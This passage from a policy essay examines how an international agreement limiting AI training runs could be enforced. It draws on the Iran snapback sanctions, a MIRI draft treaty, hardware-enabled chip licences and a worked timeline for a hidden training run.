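In most of the earlier disputes, governments began deciding how to respond only after they had found a violation. The parties to the reference agreement would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Drafters still have to write those terms, and each choice that fixes one earlier failure makes another possible.

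*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that already has many of these terms. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and is much stricter than the reference agreement. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China.

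### Agreeing on responses in advance

Obama did not say how large an attack would cross his red line in Syria or how he would respond. A treaty could instead list the likely violations, such as a late declaration, missing chips, a refused visit or a hidden training run, and attach a response to each. Allies could approve the list before anyone knew who would be accused. The list would also make it harder for a government to overlook a violation for the sake of a trade deal.

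A violator can also use a list to work out what to avoid. Assad turned to chlorine, and Russia split its missile tests into two kinds that each looked lawful. A general clause against evading the agreement would cover some of these cases, but the parties would argue about what it means. And a government that dislikes the listed response may choose not to acknowledge the violation.

The draft treaty only partly addresses these failures. The Executive Council could require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force, but the text doesn't match these responses to particular violations. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but the article on disputes sets no deadline for the Council's ruling.

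Small penalties would help where the only response available is too drastic to use early. Six months of extra inspections would be a believable response to a few hundred missing chips, whereas leaving the agreement would not. A small penalty also does less harm when the accusation turns out to be wrong. A rich government might accept the penalty and keep violating the agreement, much as Assad's government could easily tolerate losing its vote in the OPCW. Doubling the penalty for each repeat offence would make that harder, since the fifth penalty would be 16 times as large as the first.

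### How snapback restored the sanctions on Iran

A snapback clause restores penalties automatically unless a new decision stops it. This addresses Washington's fear that a veto would block any return of the sanctions on Iraq. The Security Council wrote such a clause into Resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program.

Mishra (2025) explains the procedure in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, and if the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned. Russia and China could not veto that return, although they could have vetoed new sanctions.

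France, Britain and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). On September 19, only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to continue the relief. A week later, a Russian and Chinese bid for a six-month delay also got four votes (Massoud, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, New York time. They included an arms embargo, an asset freeze and a ban on enriching uranium (RFE/RL, *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails*, 2025).

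The legal procedure took 30 days, as intended. But Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019, so the three governments had waited about six years to start it. Snapback removes the veto, but it does not make governments more willing to act.

### Who refused to apply the sanctions, and what Iran did

Russia and China said they did not recognise the snapback and would keep trading with Iran, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. Iran argued that the American withdrawal in 2018 had nullified the agreement, so the Europeans could no longer invoke its provisions. Russia added that the Europeans had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. Iran's legal case was weak, because Resolution 2231 let a European government give notice even if the United States had not complied. Its political case was stronger,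 because the United States had broken the agreement first and the snapback rule carried no penalty for that.

The Council also failed to set up the panel of experts meant to report on violations of the restored sanctions. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that members had to approve the experts by consensus and never did. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The sanctions remain formally in force. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) suggests that Western governments might form their own monitoring team, as they did for North Korea.

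Iran responded to the snapback sanctions by suspending its September 9, 2025 arrangement with the IAEA to restart inspections. The loss may have been small, because Iran and the agency had already described the unpublished text differently. Iran had stopped cooperating in June 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, so the sanctions did not cause the main break with the inspectors.

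Since those attacks, inspectors have been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. On September 9, 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The board had found Iran in non-compliance 15 months earlier. In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

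Iran's president said in September 2025 that the country would stay in the NPT. The analyst Ungar had predicted in The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025) that uneven enforcement might keep Iran in the treaty, since a government that denies the sanctions are back has less need to retaliate against them. The Russian magazine Profil reported that members of Iran's parliament had registered bills to leave the treaty by November 23, 2026.

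The sanctions did not bring Iran back into compliance, but it is hard to say how much difference they made. The United States had already restored its own, much more painful sanctions in 2018, and by September 2026 Iran had been at war again for more than six months.

### Snapback for chips

Suppose the United States eased its chip controls in return for China's compliance with the reference agreement. Under a snapback term, the controls would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless both governments agreed to continue the relief. American officials could then offer relief with less fear that they couldn't withdraw it. But chips already delivered would stay in China, so the relief should be something the United States can cut off, such as access to rented chips outside China.

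The Iranian case suggests several additions. The agreement should name its monitoring staff at the start and give them a mandate that doesn't need renewing. The Netherlands, Taiwan and the other places that make chips or chipmaking machines should commit in advance to applying the restored controls. Both sides should have the right to snap back, so that China could, for example, restore its limits on rare earths if Washington broke its promises.

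The main argument against snapback is that one government could misuse it. If Washington could restore the controls whenever it liked, Beijing would have as little reason to trust the relief as Saddam Hussein had. Requiring evidence with each complaint, and ending the penalty if an inspection found nothing, would reduce that risk but also slow the penalty down.

### Relief and amnesty

Iraq never learned how much proof of disarmament would be enough. Stating the conditions for relief would address that failure, provided the violator could meet them. Requiring a violator to run 8,000 specified chips under monitoring for 90 days is better than requiring it to delete every copy of a model, because nobody could confirm the deletion. Meeting the conditions should also not depend on another government's cooperation. One European condition for postponing snapback was that Iran resume talks with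 the United States, and Iran's foreign minister said that France had been unable to get American approval for a compromise.

A violator could meet easy conditions for relief and still keep what it had learned. An enforcer can also add conditions later, as the United States did with Iraq. An agreement can prevent this by making relief automatic once monitors certify that the violator has met the original conditions.

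An amnesty would address the cheater's dilemma, in which admitting a violation brings as much punishment as hiding it. The first declarations under an AI agreement will contain omissions, some of them innocent. The agreement could give each government 90 days to correct its inventory without penalty, provided it puts the newly declared chips under monitoring. South Korea is a rough precedent. It disclosed its secret nuclear experiments in 2004 and was not referred to the Security Council.

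Limiting an amnesty to violations that began before the agreement took effect would remove the risk that it could reward a government for breaking the rules and then confessing. For later violations, a government that confessed before anyone accused it could get a reduced penalty. But no clause can stop the other side from becoming more suspicious after a confession, as Western analysts did after Iraq's admissions in 1995.

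### Penalties that need no consent

The draft treaty's most forceful answer to a veto or an uncooperative violator is "Protective Actions". If a party had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb it, after trying other measures if time allowed. It would have to announce what would make it stop, whereas Saddam was never told what would end the sanctions on Iraq. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

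That promise is hard to believe between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues cite Operation Desert Fox in 1998 and the bombing of Iran in June 2025 as precedents, but inspectors lost access after both. Force might still be useful as a threat against a weaker country outside the agreement, but it would probably either go unused between the United States and China or start a war.

A second proposal would build the penalty into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip, prove what the chip had done and, if the parties wished, restrict what it could do. The processors would only supply evidence under a verification-based agreement, but under a ruleset-based one they would block forbidden computations, such as training a model above a set size before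 it passes safety checks.

Aarne and Petrie think that verification alone may be more stable than hardware rules. With verification alone, a government that caught its rival cheating could drop its own restraint at once. Under hardware rules, a government that had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. But hardware rules would also stop a government from leaving the agreement overnight, and would give others time to react while it built unrestricted chips.

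The main penalty for cheating on a verification-based agreement would be that everyone else stopped complying. Iklé called this kind of response a restorative measure and thought it too weak to deter cheating. Aarne and Petrie reply that a renewed race would endanger the cheater too. In their model, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to keep both sides in the agreement if each values winning the race at about 1.5 times the present balance of power, and if cheating first gives at most a 75 percent chance of winning. That risk would not deter a government that valued a lasting lead far more highly. Aarne and Petrie expect other states to retaliate in other ways as well, but their paper largely leaves out conventional enforcement, so it offers a drafter little help with imposing or lifting sanctions.

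They also describe operating licences, which would come closest to a penalty that needs no consent. A chip would stop working unless it regularly received a signed licence. Each side could hold one of the signatures needed for the other's chips, and withholding it would be a quick and easily reversed penalty. Licences would also help with a problem like Iraq's missing records, because a government that had really lost 5,000 chips could ask for their licences to lapse instead of having to prove where they went.

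Licences would work only on chips that had the processor, so they would not cover older chips or secretly made ones. Each government would also have to let its main rival shut down computers that its economy depended on. Aarne and Petrie suggest always allowing small clusters and previously approved work, which would make the arrangement easier to accept and the penalty milder.

### Thresholds that change on a schedule

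A fixed threshold covers less as training becomes more efficient, and either government could block a new agreement to lower it. A better default would be for the threshold to fall every year unless both governments agreed to keep it.

The draft treaty lets its technical staff adjust definitions, subject to the Executive Council's veto, and requires a full review every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability drops sixfold a year, it will have fallen by a factor of 216 by the first review. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly drop, which gives a factor of 27. They would slow the drop by banning research into more efficient training, enforced by interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside some organizations. The ban would address the cause, but enforcing it would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

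Aarne and Petrie propose that each set of chip rules expire after a period such as three months, so that governments have to keep reviewing them. A majority of the states in charge could extend the old rules during a disagreement, which would prevent one state from using the threat of expiry to force concessions. This safeguard would fail in an agreement between two states, because a majority would require both of them.

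Automatic reductions also have a limit. A threshold that starts at 10²⁶ and falls sixfold a year reaches 10²⁴ in about two years and seven months. At that level, on the earlier assumptions, about 320 chips could complete a forbidden run in three months. Many more companies would have to declare their work, and a secret cluster would be much easier to hide. A schedule could keep the agreement useful for a few years, but the parties would need to find another way to measure dangerous capability within that time.

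### Sharing sensitive evidence

The United States took more than four years to give the public a useful account of Russia's missile tests. An AI agreement could prepare for such delays by having each government clear a few foreign experts in advance to see secret evidence. The experts would then tell their own governments whether it was convincing. The agreement could also list details, such as a site's location, that an accuser must publish at once because the accused already knows them. The experts might leak secrets or reach their governments' preferred conclusion, but allies would no longer have to take the accuser's word.

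The draft treaty creates an office to collect intelligence from member countries, but it requires the treaty's technical staff to pass everything they receive to both the United States and China. An American tip about a secret Chinese data centre would therefore go straight to Beijing. The United States would probably withhold such a tip, and the office would receive little useful intelligence. A better rule would let the accusing country withhold its sources from the accused until inspectors had arrived.

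Informants would matter most for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues would offer informants asylum and forbid retaliation against them, but are more cautious about paying them, which could look like bribing citizens to betray their country. In 2026, the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and Iran objected.

### One violation, from alert to penalty

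Suppose China has reported 8,000 chips as scrapped, and an informant tells Washington that they are running in a factory. Under the earlier assumptions, the chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. The tip comes in the fourth month of the run. The first deadlines below come from the draft treaty, and the later ones are illustrative.

| Day | What happens | Earlier failure that could recur |
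|---|---|---|
| 0 | Washington files a complaint that names the site but not the informant | Washington stays silent to protect other business, as it did over Soviet violations |
| 2 | Beijing has acknowledged the complaint within 36 hours | Beijing says it has looked into the matter and considers it closed, as Russia did |
| 5 | Beijing explains what the site does | The explanation is false but plausible, like the bad meat at Sverdlovsk |
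| 7 | Washington demands a visit | A veto blocks it, as one could have blocked an investigation of Soviet biological weapons |
| 8 | Inspectors enter within 24 hours | Staff remove the evidence first, as in Iraq |
| 22 | Inspectors report after two weeks | Gaps in the records fit both guilt and innocence, as in Iraq |
| 30 | The first penalty begins unless both governments agree to stop it | Other countries refuse to apply it, as Russia and China did over Iran |
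| 60 | Heavier penalties begin if the chips are still unmonitored | The enforcers tire or disagree, as they did over Iraq |
| 150 | Penalties end after 90 days of monitored compliance | Washington adds new conditions, as it did with Iraq |

The visit is the weakest step because under the draft treaty it would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so China could block an inspection of its own site. The CWC handles this better on paper, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The reference agreement could drop the vote and treat a refusal as a violation. The penalty for refusing would have to be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst violation inspectors might find, or a state hiding such a violation would be better off refusing.

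Even 24 hours is long enough to wipe a machine. The draft treaty lets officials watch the site during the wait and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would help stop anyone from removing the chips. It would not stop someone from sending the model weights out over a cable. Inspectors might therefore find 8,000 idle chips and no record of what the chips had computed. The agreement should make possession of undeclared chips a violation in itself, so that nobody has to prove how the chips were used.

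If everything went to plan, the first penalty would come in the fifth month of a year-long training run, when stopping the run could still deny China the model. If China had used 32,000 chips and finished in three months, a penalty on the same timetable would come after the model was trained and could only punish China.

The deterrence condition gives a rough idea of what such terms could achieve. In the earlier example, where the violator expected to gain 109, the penalty had to exceed 400. If prepared terms raised the chance of punishment from three in ten to eight in ten, a penalty of about 151 would be enough. If quick action also took back half the gain, a penalty of 97 would be enough. These terms would raise the chance of detection much less, since detection in this case depended on an informant.
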